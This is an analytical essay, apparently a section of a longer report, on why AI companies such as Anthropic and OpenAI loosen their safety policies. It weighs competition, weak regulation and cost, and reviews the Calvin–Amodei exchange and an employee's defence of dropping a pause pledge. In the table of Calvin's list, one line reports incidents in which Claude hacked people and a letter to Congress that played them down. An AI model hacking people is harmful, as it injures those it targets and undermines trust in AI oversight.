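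The explanation that companies are learning would be more convincing if they sometimes restored rules they had loosened. If Anthropic relaxed a rule, later tests suggested that the old rule was about right, and the company restored it even though this delayed a model, that would look like learning. If new evidence of danger only ever leads to new reports, and never to restoring the old limits, the learning explanation will be much harder to believe. OpenAI's stricter monitoring after the break-in at Hugging Face is encouraging, but it will be a better example once the company writes it into its framework.

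### Can anyone separate the drivers?

It may not be possible to separate the causes of changes to a whole safety policy, because they overlap. Competition often affects safety policies through release dates. OpenAI and Anthropic launched major models on the same day in February 2026, and a company in that position faces pressure from both a rival and a deadline. Weak regulation matters largely because it leaves rivals free to continue developing models.

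Anthropic's pause pledge shows why it makes no sense to assign each cause a percentage of the responsibility. The company could have paused and kept its position if it had no rivals, or if a law had made everyone pause. If Anthropic dropped the pledge only because it had strong rivals and there was no such law, both conditions were necessary, and we can't divide the responsibility between them, just as we can't say how much of a fire is due to fuel and how much to oxygen.

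On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that made the race look much closer, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Anthropic's staff were discussing something like version 3.0 that month. Either event could explain the timing, so the dates are not much help in choosing between them.

The best case for separating the drivers rests on single clauses rather than whole documents. The promise to keep out foreign intelligence services points to a lack of government help, and the May 2025 footnote about insiders points to a product launch. Neither clause fully settles the motive, but each narrows the possible explanations far more than an argument about the revision as a whole does.

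A company also helps create the pressures it cites. One critic of version 3.0 argued that the point of a commitment is to prevent the situation in which keeping it would be a bad idea. He compared Anthropic to a nuclear power that suffers a first strike and then decides that retaliating would do no good. The decision may be sensible at that moment, but the threat of retaliation was supposed to prevent the strike. If rivals had believed Anthropic's pledge, perhaps they would have raced less.

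The comparison is weak in one respect, because retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause by Anthropic would give its rivals a chance to catch up. A believable pledge could still have reassured a company racing mainly out of fear of Anthropic, but it would not have scared any company into stopping.

Another critic made a similar argument about politics. Karnofsky had written that there was too little political will to slow AI down. The critic replied that AI companies' leaders influence political will and could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. To the extent that this is true, Anthropic can't treat weak regulation purely as an outside cause. Its employees can fairly point to its support for state laws, though the leaked federal draft weakens their case.

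A cleaner test would change one driver while the others stayed the same. The release pause that Eadicicco reported may provide one, since Anthropic's competitors and the government carry on much as before. If Anthropic loosens a costly clause during a long pause with no launch in sight, a release date will be a poor explanation. A binding federal law on all the leading developers would similarly isolate competition. If the companies then restored their old pause pledges, rivals were probably the main obstacle; if not, cost or convenience would look more important.

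### Calvin and Amodei compare lists

All four disagreements came up in an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that on 19 October 2026 Calvin wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the criticism of its draft bill. Calvin also listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions of his own.

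In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Amodei's reply and summarises both lists. Calvin's items fall into three groups according to how Amodei answered them.

| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; deals for $500 billion in computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, which began before he called for a slower pace |
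| Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, without its unilateral pause pledge; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Changes that gave Anthropic necessary flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked people; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Things Anthropic could have handled better, for which he took responsibility |

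Amodei's own list covered the past year and consisted of choices that he said had made AI safer at a high commercial cost:

- helping to pass California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and arguing for a stronger version
- filters against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a sales argument
- holding back the Mythos models from general release between February and June
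- publishing a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*
- refusing the Pentagon's demands
- supporting export controls
- turning away companies under Chinese control
- publishing extensive reports on its models
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Some of these sacrifices were clearly real. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying Mythos, and by October the company thought a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. A company that always put its position in the race first would have released Mythos earlier. Calvin's list can't explain the delay, and Amodei's can't explain the draft bill.

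But each man chose nine examples that supported his own view and could probably have found nine more, so counting them doesn't show who is right. Amodei believes his list far outweighs Calvin's, but there is no common unit for comparing a chip team with a lawsuit risk or a biology filter.

Most items on the lists also don't address why companies change their safety policies. Only two of Calvin's concern safety frameworks. Amodei's show that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial loss, but not why it dropped a particular promise. A company could rewrite its policy in February to stay competitive and still make an expensive sacrifice in April.

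The fact that a choice hurt a company also doesn't establish why the company made it. Mowshowitz agrees that Amodei's choices hurt Anthropic a lot, and doesn't think any of them were "nefarious schemes". But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did, including in ways the public couldn't see. If so, those choices are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do when free to decide.

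Amodei's broader defence is even harder to test. He says Anthropic's strategy is to raise the industry's standards by example, and that this works much better for a company at the frontier. By that reasoning, the chip team and the computing deals also serve safety, because they keep Anthropic at the frontier. He may be right, but hardly any competitive decision could count as evidence against this defence.

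A complete record of every time safety staff asked for a delay or an expensive safeguard over a fixed period would be far more useful than a third list. It would also include what the company decided each time and what it knew about its rivals, its launch dates and the law. Outside evaluators with permanent access to Anthropic could perhaps compile one. If it showed that safety staff usually got what they asked for except when a rival was close behind, Calvin and Amodei would both have to change their accounts a little.

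### An employee's case that cost was not the reason

Amodei defended the policy change only briefly. Another Anthropic employee had argued for it at greater length in the online discussion that followed version 3.0. A critic had asked what could count as a serious violation of the policy if the company would predictably change it once it became too burdensome.

The employee rejected that description, arguing that updating a policy is different from violating it. The employee thought the problem with version 2 was that following it would have led to bad outcomes, regardless of the cost, and that version 3.0 was a better response to how the world had turned out. Governments had done less about catastrophic risks than the employee had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments.

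The employee denies that cost was the reason and cites competition and politics instead. But the denial depends on what "costly" means. If following version 2 would have been bad because Anthropic would have fallen behind, then it would have been costly in that sense. The real disagreement between the employee and the critic is whether falling behind would have harmed only the company or everyone else as well.

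The employee named several serious violations, including knowingly misleading a reader of a Risk Report, punishing someone who reports a breach, and ignoring the promise to delay while Anthropic is in the lead. That promise, which is in an appendix on competitors, offers the best test of the employee's view. If Anthropic has a clear lead and holds back a model until its safeguards are ready, at great expense, the claim that it dropped the old pledge for reasons other than cost will be much more credible. If it instead concludes, just when the promise would apply, that its lead was never significant, the critic will have been right.
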